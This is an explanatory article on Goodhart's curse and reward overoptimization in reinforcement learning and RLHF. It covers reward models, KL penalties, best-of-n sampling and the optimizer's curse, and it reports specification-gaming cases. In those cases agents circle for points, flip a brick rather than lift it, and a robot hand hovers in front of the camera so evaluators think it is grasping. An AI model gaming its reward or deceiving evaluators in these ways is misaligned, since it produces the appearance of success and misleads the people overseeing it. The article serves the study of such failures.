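# Goodhart's curse and the overoptimization of misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning and RLHF

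## Proxy rewards, reward models and the ways of optimizing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Designers choose the score, and it rarely captures everything they want. Mild optimization of an imperfect score usually helps, but strong optimization tends to favor behavior that the score overrates. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this tendency Goodhart's curse. Past some point, the results can get worse by the designers' own standard while the score keeps rising. This matters particularly for language models, because developers train many of them using scores from another neural network that has learned from human judgments.

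### Rewards, written and learned

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule by which the thermostat picks actions; formally, it assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The return adds up the rewards of a whole episode of $T$ steps:

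$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

A household that buys a thermostat wants a comfortable room, and presumably also a modest fuel bill and a heater that does not click on and off all night. The score used to train the thermostat leaves out the fuel bill and the clicking. The true reward, V, is what the designers want, and the proxy reward, U, is the score that training maximizes. A proxy reward is misspecified if it differs from the true reward.

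*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes proxy rewards that people write by hand from those that an algorithm infers from human feedback. The thermostat's reward is handwritten, as is a program that checks whether a piece of code passes its tests. Nobody knows how to write a program that answers a question like "How helpful is this response?", and having people carefully check every response costs too much. OpenAI therefore trains a network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and uses its predictions as U. A handwritten reward mostly errs by omission, and someone reading the code might notice what is missing. A learned reward can err wherever the training data were sparse, and reading the code doesn't reveal where that is.

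### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model against a learned reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They started with a language model already trained by supervised learning to imitate human summaries, then followed three steps.

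The first is to collect comparisons. A labeler reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. The published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. On a subset of the comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. So the data are a noisy record of V even before any network is trained on them.

Next comes the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took the supervised model and added an output layer that produces a single number for a post and a summary. To turn comparisons into numbers they relied on an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which every item has a hidden strength and the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. The training loss is

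$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(U_\theta(x,y_c) - U_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the post (in general, the prompt), $y_c$ the summary that the labeler chose, $y_r$ the one the labeler rejected, and $D$ the set of comparisons. $U_\theta$ is the score from the reward model with parameters $\theta$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen summary scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the predicted chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training changes $\theta$ to make the average loss small.

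The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary until it is set by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

The third step optimizes the policy. For a language model the policy is its distribution over responses: the prompt plays the part of the state, the whole response counts as one action, and a single score arrives at the end, with no discounting. The score that the policy maximizes includes a penalty:

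$$R(x,y) = U_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is that probability under the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a summary that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.35 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say that it discourages the policy from settling on one kind of response and keeps the responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, where the scores can be trusted to some extent. The penalty doesn't correct the errors in U, but it reduces the reward the policy gets for moving toward responses that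 exploit them.

The algorithm that does the optimizing is usually PPO, proximal policy optimization, or a relative of it. PPO works in rounds. The current policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A further network, the value function, predicts what score to expect, and the difference between outcome and prediction is the advantage, $A$. PPO then makes tokens (words or fragments of words) with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, by maximizing the average of

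$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

in which $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. Once a good token has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, a further increase gains nothing until the next batch.

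Clipping limits the policy's step within one round, but many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started. The KL penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting point no matter how many rounds have passed. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include the KL penalty, while many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers have turned it off.

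### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling can also optimize a proxy, without further training. It draws n responses from the starting model, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The method is crude but works well. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning.

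Comparing an optimizer that trains with one that only selects takes some common measure of how hard each has pushed. Researchers use the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favors responses that $\pi_0$ would seldom give. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. People often speak of "KL distance", although the value changes when the two policies trade places, which a true distance does not allow. OpenAI offers a way to picture the scale. Suppose a policy keeps drawing from the starting model until a response falls into some favored set, and then returns that response. Its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Ten nats therefore correspond to holding out for one response in about 22,000.

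For best-of-n there is a formula. Place the starting model's responses on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest) according to their rank. A single draw lands anywhere on the scale with equal probability, and the best of n draws lands at position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density. This equals $\log n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\log u$, and that average is $-1/n$. So

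$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The derivation assumes that no two draws ever tie. A language model can produce the same response twice, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound. The extreme case makes this plain: a model that always gives the same response has moved zero nats however large n is.

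Best-of-n suits light optimization because its distance from the starting policy grows only logarithmically, with each eightfold increase in n adding about two nats. Training can move the policy much further. With the same reward model and starting policy, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies that ended 3.8 nats from the start with $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 nats with 0.07 and 19.0 nats with 0.05. Best-of-n would need several hundred million samples per answer to reach 19.0 nats.

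KL divergence from the starting policy is a fair measure of how far a single method has gone, but a poor one for comparing methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-n and PPO reached the same average proxy reward, labelers judged their summaries about equally good, even though the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence. Some of the changes PPO makes during training evidently have little to do with the score.

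### Goodhart's law

The worry about optimizing a proxy is older than RLHF and comes from economics. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was writing about regularities that a government tries to steer by, whereas the popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," covers any metric. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law arguably came first. It holds that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more others will corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor.

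A single law turned out to cover several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four; the examples here apply them to reward models.

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for a large error, because the score is the true value plus noise. The summary that a reward model scores highest out of 64 is probably good, and probably not quite as good as its score.
- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the relationship between score and goal differs from the one in ordinary data. A policy may learn to repeat rare tokens, to take a case that Lambert mentions, because an accident of the reward model's training gives them high scores.
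- Causal: someone intervenes on the score, or on something that merely accompanies the goal, and the link between score and goal breaks. Longer answers may win comparisons because they tend to contain more information, and a policy that pads its answers supplies the length without the information.
- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the choice of metric. A company that knew a developer was training a reward model on public votes could flood the site with votes for answers that recommend its products.

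These often occur together, and every inexact proxy is subject to the regressional kind. The causal kind depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n only selects among answers the starting model would have written, so the longer ones still tend to contain more information. Reinforcement learning changes how the model produces answers and can introduce padding. The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims, but the other three can occur when a policy is simply optimized to raise its score, whether or not it has aims.

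### Gap, overoptimization and reward hacking

Writers on reinforcement learning often run three notions together: a gap between proxy and true reward, overoptimization, and reward hacking.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap for a given policy as the expected proxy reward minus the expected true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so its gap has the opposite sign. The gap is meaningful only if U and V share a scale. A reward model does not guarantee this, because adding 10 to all its scores changes the gap but not what the policy learns. Rankings are therefore worth checking too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls a reward misspecified when it fails to order outputs as the true reward does.

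Overoptimization is the stage of optimization at which the proxy reward U still rises while the true reward V falls. In a made-up training run with both rewards on a common scale, U averages 2 and V averages 1 at the start, 5 and 3 halfway through, and 8 and 2 at the end. The gap widens throughout, from 1 to 2 to 6, but the policy improves by the designers' standard in the first half, so overoptimization begins only after that. As Lambert points out, overoptimization also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can score well on new prompts too, but the score measures the wrong thing.

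Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high proxy reward by exploiting an error in the proxy. It can occur without overoptimization, because an exploit may be present from the first step, or may raise U and leave V unchanged. Not every error leads to reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes bad outputs with moderate proxy rewards, which are too low for the policy to settle on those outputs but can still slow learning because the policy keeps producing similar ones for a while.

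Whether an exploitable error is in the reward or the environment is sometimes a judgment call. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Suppose the thermostat's sensor hangs right above the heater, and the policy learns to keep the sensor at 70°F while the rest of the room stays cold. The owner could treat this as a flaw in the environment and move the sensor, or as a flaw in the reward and average the readings of several sensors.

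Definitions of reward hacking vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses the term whenever an action's proxy reward is far above its true reward, which is only a gap in the usage above. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more careful criterion, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is truly better. Hackability in this sense is a property of the two reward functions, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that it does not determine whether the trained policy will do well, badly or disastrously.

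## Wrong rewards in games, robotics and simulators

Researchers have learned about the effects of flawed rewards mostly by training agents on them and watching what the agents do. The best-known early cases date from 1998 to 2018 and come from games and simulated robots. The learners were small by today's standards, but their failures are easy to follow because anyone could watch the behavior and compare it with the task.

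### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A reward for arrival alone would have taught the program very little, since an untrained program keeps falling over and never reaches the goal. A common solution is shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. In their first experiments, the program received a reward for driving toward the goal but no penalty for driving away from it.

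The agent learned to ride the bicycle in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. It earned reward while approaching the goal on half of each circle and received no penalty for moving away on the other half. Suppose the reward were one point per meter of approach and the goal lay 1,000 meters away. A straight ride would earn 1,000 points once, while a circle with a radius of 20 meters would earn about 40 points per lap and pull ahead after about 25 laps. The missing penalty matters only because the agent can repeat the rewarded half of the circle indefinitely.

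### Shaping rewards that cancel

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the optimal policy. Their method starts from a potential, a number $\Phi(s)$ that the designer assigns to every state $s$. The extra reward for a step is the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

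Here $s$ is the state before action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent trains on $R + F$, where $R$ is the reward without shaping. For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. The agent then gains one point for each meter it moves toward the goal and loses one for each meter it moves away.

On a closed loop these rewards cancel. Take a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ that ends where it began, so that $s_n = s_0$, and leave out discounting by setting $\gamma = 1$. The shaping rewards add up to

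$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0) = 0$$

because every potential in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives a small example. A bicycle can stand at four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and entering the goal earns 100. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, that move earns 2 and the move back loses 1. Going back and forth then earns 1 point each time, so the agent does best by never finishing. The problem disappears if the bonus is instead the change in potential between positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. A move to the right still earns 2, but the move back now loses 4, so the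 round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the shaping rewards around a single loop no longer cancel exactly, but the result still holds. Over an endless run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

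The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy under $R$, so if $R$ rewards the wrong thing, the optimal policy will still maximize it. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, which a learner with limited training may never reach. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, but knowing those returns would make training almost unnecessary, so in practice people use rough estimates such as distance. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has instead relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

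### A boat that skipped the race

Most people take the aim of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and so included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

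The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

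For human players, the score is probably a decent proxy for progress, since people who are trying to win pass the targets on their way around the course. Nothing in the training kept the agent on the course, and because the targets in the lagoon reappear, it could keep scoring there without making progress. This breakdown in the link between points and progress is an example of Goodhart's law in its extremal form.

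*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. That explains the circling, but making the shaping reward potential-based would not have been enough to make the boat race. If the potential $\Phi$ counted the targets currently knocked over, the boat would lose the reward for each target when it reappeared, and a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing. But the score came from the targets, so the agent would have had little reason to do anything else either. The boat needed a reward for finishing the race, which is a correction to $R$ that potential-based shaping cannot make.

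### An arm that turned over a brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when only stacked bricks earned a reward, because random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack. The DeepMind team therefore rewarded intermediate stages too. In the published version, each time step earns 0.125 if the fingers are around the first brick, 0.25 if that brick is lifted, and 1 if the bricks are stacked. A brick counts as lifted if it is at least 3 centimeters above the table, which the team assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

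While designing these rewards, the team once calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the underside. Flipping the brick over raises its underside, so the arm learned to do that instead of picking the brick up. Krakovna and colleagues add that a fuller description of success would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. A designer could easily overlook these conditions before seeing the arm flip the brick.

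Flipping the brick may not have been the best policy even under the flawed reward. If the published reward values were already in use, a stacked brick earned four times as much per step as a flipped one. The arm would then have settled on flipping because it is much easier to discover than grasping and stacking, and a stronger optimizer might have learned to stack. Krakovna and colleagues expect the opposite in general, that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Later experiments that vary the capability of agents provide direct evidence on this question.

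Potential-based shaping could in principle have fixed the brick-stacking problem, because the reward for stacking was correct and the mistake was in the reward for an intermediate stage. If that intermediate reward had been written in potential-based form, stacking would have remained optimal even with height measured at the brick's underside. Shaping would not have helped if the height of the underside had been the whole reward.

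Popov and colleagues also saw the arm hold on to a brick without stacking it, because it would have stopped receiving the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. In other runs it gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. After they fixed these problems, the final policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that the reward for stacked bricks was enough, without intermediate rewards, when episodes began at random points along the path of an arm that could already do the task.

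### A hand that only seemed to grasp

Learning the reward from people avoids listing every condition by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was closer to the intended behavior. They trained a reward model on the answers while the agent was still learning, and kept sending new clips for comparison. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

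In another task, OpenAI wanted a robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead hovered between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The evaluators could not judge depth from the video and preferred these clips. The proxy reward was a prediction of their approval, and that prediction may have been perfectly accurate. But the evaluators were approving the wrong behavior, so more comparisons of the same videos would only have reinforced the error. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate depth.

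### Atari agents and frozen reward models

A reward model can also be wrong when every label is correct. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and a program labeled them by checking which clip had the higher true reward. On Pong, a table tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent encounters different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward.

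In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied the problem in nine games. Six were standard test games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. They chose the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because an agent exploring at random rarely finds a reward in them. They used the game score to represent the true reward and hid it from the agent.

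Each agent first learned to imitate recordings of a human expert. It then trained for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000, on rewards from a reward model. After each round, a program used the game score to label new pairs of clips from the agent's latest play, and the reward model trained further on all the labels so far. In the version with the most labels, the reward model received 6,800. Each label compared two 25-step clips, so the labels covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

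Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside their reward models. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it showed overoptimization as defined above, with the predicted reward climbing dramatically while the game score plummeted.

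Each of these reward models had guided one agent to a good score, and Ibarz and colleagues found that most of them matched the game's reward reasonably well. The match was closer over stretches of 1,000 steps than over stretches of 25. They think this coarseness made the models exploitable in games where an agent can take advantage of badly timed rewards. For instance, a model might give a reward when the player approaches a treasure instead of when the player picks it up. The totals come out right on a normal playthrough, but an agent can collect the reward repeatedly by approaching, backing away and approaching again, much as the bicycle did.

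Comparison labels also contain little information about the size of a reward. The label is the same whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. In games like Montezuma's Revenge, many pairs consist of two clips in which the agent scores no points, and the model learns little from these.

The original agents sometimes found exploits too. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when they added errors to the labels. But once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips and received poor labels, so its predicted reward fell. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. A frozen model has been corrected for the exploits its original agent tried, but a new agent may find others. The summarization models of Stiennon and colleagues also trained against a frozen reward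 model, so they resemble the frozen runs more closely than the original ones.

Fresh labels help only to the extent that they reflect the true reward. When Ibarz and colleagues hired people to do the labeling, the results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Mistakes in 5% to 10% of the labels were part of the reason, but the annotators also had their own ideas about good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Further feedback kept training the agent on these preferences. Even correct labels did not guarantee success. In Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons did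 worse than agents that only imitated the expert, unless Ibarz and colleagues also used the expert's recordings as examples of preferred play.

### Collections of cases

Several people have compiled lists of such cases. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of what they call specification gaming, which is behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term is a little broader than reward hacking because they count the training environment as part of the specification. In one example, a simulated robot that was meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a flaw in the simulated physics made possible.

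The lists show that these failures happen with very different algorithms and with both handwritten and learned rewards. They can't be used to estimate how common the failures are, because people submit surprising failures rather than runs that worked as intended, and failures that nobody noticed are missing. The length of a list also depends on publicity. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions a number of new submissions after the list attracted attention.

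Stories also change when they are retold. In *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, the bicycle rides in "tiny circles", although a circle with a radius of 50 meters is 100 meters across. The same list includes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball, and the source for that story is a personal communication to Stuart Russell. Retellings of the flipped brick story usually omit the 95.5% success rate that followed.

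To estimate how often misspecified rewards cause failures, researchers would have to choose a set of tasks in advance and count the successes too. Ibarz and colleagues come closest with their experiment on frozen reward models, in which performance collapsed in three of nine games. But those were the three games they had added for their difficulty, and none of the six standard games showed a comparable drop.

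## Why picking the highest score picks overestimates

The rewards for the bicycle, the boat and the robot arm each contained a mistake identifiable in hindsight. But optimization can favor overrated options even when the score contains no such mistake and is right on average for every option. Oil engineers described the effect in auctions decades before it became a concern in AI.

### The winner's curse

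Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill on one piece of land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own experts' estimate. These estimates are right on average, but some are too high and others too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971. Thaler applies the term "winner's curse" both to winners who lose money and to those who earn less than they expected.

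*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) tested this on business students with jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. According to Thaler, the students' estimates averaged $5.13, below the true value. The winning bid still averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions.

Real oil auctions are harder to interpret. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that companies lost money on average, while another, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that they made a profit. The second analysis is better evidence for the curse because it also estimated how each company would have done with different bids, and found that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

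A careful bidder can avoid the curse by asking what the land is probably worth if every other company's estimate is lower.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the same thing happens without rival bidders, when one person estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

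The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes only a few lines. Let option $i$ have the true value $V_i$ and the estimate $U_i$, with $\mathbb{E}[U_i] = V_i$ for every option. Call the option with the highest estimate $i^*$ and the truly best option $b$. Because $b$ is truly the best, $V_{i^*} \le V_b$. Because $i^*$ has the highest estimate, $U_{i^*} \ge U_b$. Subtracting gives

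$$U_{i^*} - V_{i^*} \;\ge\; U_b - V_b$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of $b$ is unbiased and the identity of $b$ doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the estimates sometimes put another option ahead of $b$.

The proof does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large, but the size of the overestimate depends on all of these. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, and this average rises as options are added. Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average.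 The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributed that figure to an error in their simulation.

Errors that the options share do less damage. If an oil company overestimates the amount of oil in a field, every plan for developing the field looks too good, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. A shared error is as likely to be an underestimate as an overestimate, so it adds nothing to the average disappointment.

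The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, and that the decision need not be bad. This is right if all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options beforehand. The option with the highest estimate is then still the best guess, but the decision maker should expect its value to be lower than estimated.

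### Why uncertain options win

Picking the highest estimate leads to worse decisions when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, the article in which Yudkowsky introduced that term, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and their estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100.

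The highest of five normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking good action has an estimate of about 12.3. A bad action beats this if its error is above 32.3, or 0.323 standard deviations, which has a probability of 37%. All five bad actions fall short with a probability of about

$$0.627^5 \approx 0.10$$

so a decision maker who trusts the estimates picks a bad action about nine times in ten. The chosen action has an average estimate of about 99 and an average true value of about −17. Picking at random would give −5. Every estimate is unbiased, and yet following them is worse than ignoring them.

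Noisy estimates can lead to worse choices even when the options they describe are as good on average as the others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. For half of them, the errors in the estimates were four times as large as for the others. One of these noisier charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time. In this simulation, a donor who chose the charity with the highest estimate among the other 15 would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest overall.

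For a reward model, the noisy options are responses for which it had little training data. If it scores some of those far too high and others far too low, an optimizer seeking the highest score will select the ones scored too high. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't require listing and comparing the options. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that raises estimated reward, also follows upward errors.

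### Overestimation inside Q-learning

Some reinforcement learning algorithms suffer from the optimizer's curse internally, even with a perfectly correct reward. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

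where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The algorithm needs the value of the best next action, and it uses the highest estimate instead. That estimate is too high on average, and the update copies the excess into the estimate for the current action.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrates the effect on roulette. The player can place any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away, which is worth $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the right policy is to walk away. After 100,000 trials, each updating every action, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent that acted on these estimates would always bet.

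The inflation starts early because $\eta$ was $1/n$ on the $n$th trial in this experiment, so the first outcome replaced the initial estimate. A bet on a single number that won would then have an estimated value of $35. Every bet leads back to the same table, so on the next trial the algorithm would add 0.95 times $35 to the target for all of them. An error shared by all the bets fades slowly, because the $n$th trial removes only a fraction $0.05/n$ of it. Between trial 1,000 and trial 100,000 it shrinks by only about a fifth, even if no new errors arise. With a learning rate that falls more slowly, van Hasselt still got values of about $9.60. Walking away has no noise, so its value isn't inflated, which puts it at the same disadvantage as the five good actions in Yudkowsky's example.

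Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, separates choosing an action from valuing it. It keeps two tables of estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, trained on different experiences. To update $Q^A$, it finds the action $a^*$ with the highest value in $Q^A$, but uses the value of $a^*$ from $Q^B$ in the target. An action that looks good in $Q^A$ because of a lucky reward has probably not been equally lucky in $Q^B$. If both sets of estimates are unbiased and independent, the value from $Q^B$ is on average the true value of $a^*$, which can't exceed the value of the best action. It can be lower, since $a^*$ may be the wrong choice, so the method sometimes underestimates.

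In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not significantly underestimate them. It also collected much more reward in a small maze with random rewards. But after 10,000 steps, its value estimate for the starting position was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's, so its advantage in the maze came from better choices.

In these cases the reward is right and only the estimate of future reward is wrong. The casino's payouts are exactly what the designers care about, and more play eventually corrects the estimates. Even ordinary Q-learning converges to the true values under standard conditions. If the reward were wrong, more play would make the agent more confident in the wrong values, and two tables trained on the same faulty reward would share the error.

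### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before choosing, the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes what the true values of such options are usually like. Suppose the true values are normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_V$, and the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_E$. The best guess at the true value of an option with estimate $U$ is then

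$$\hat V = wU + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_E/\sigma_V)^2}$$

In titotal's simulation, $m$ is 0 and $\sigma_V$ is 100 lives. For a charity with $\sigma_E = 50$, the weight $w$ is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For a speculative charity with $\sigma_E = 200$, the weight is 0.2, so the same estimate shrinks to 50. titotal found that after this correction, a speculative charity had the highest estimate only 10% of the time, and that choosing by the corrected estimates saved more lives than any of the simpler strategies.

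An unbiased estimate can still need correcting. "Unbiased" means that an option truly worth 200 gets an estimate of 200 on average, but a decision maker knows the estimate and has to infer the true value. Charities truly worth 200 lives are more common than charities truly worth 300, so an estimate of 250 is more often an overestimate for a charity worth 200 than an underestimate for one worth 300.

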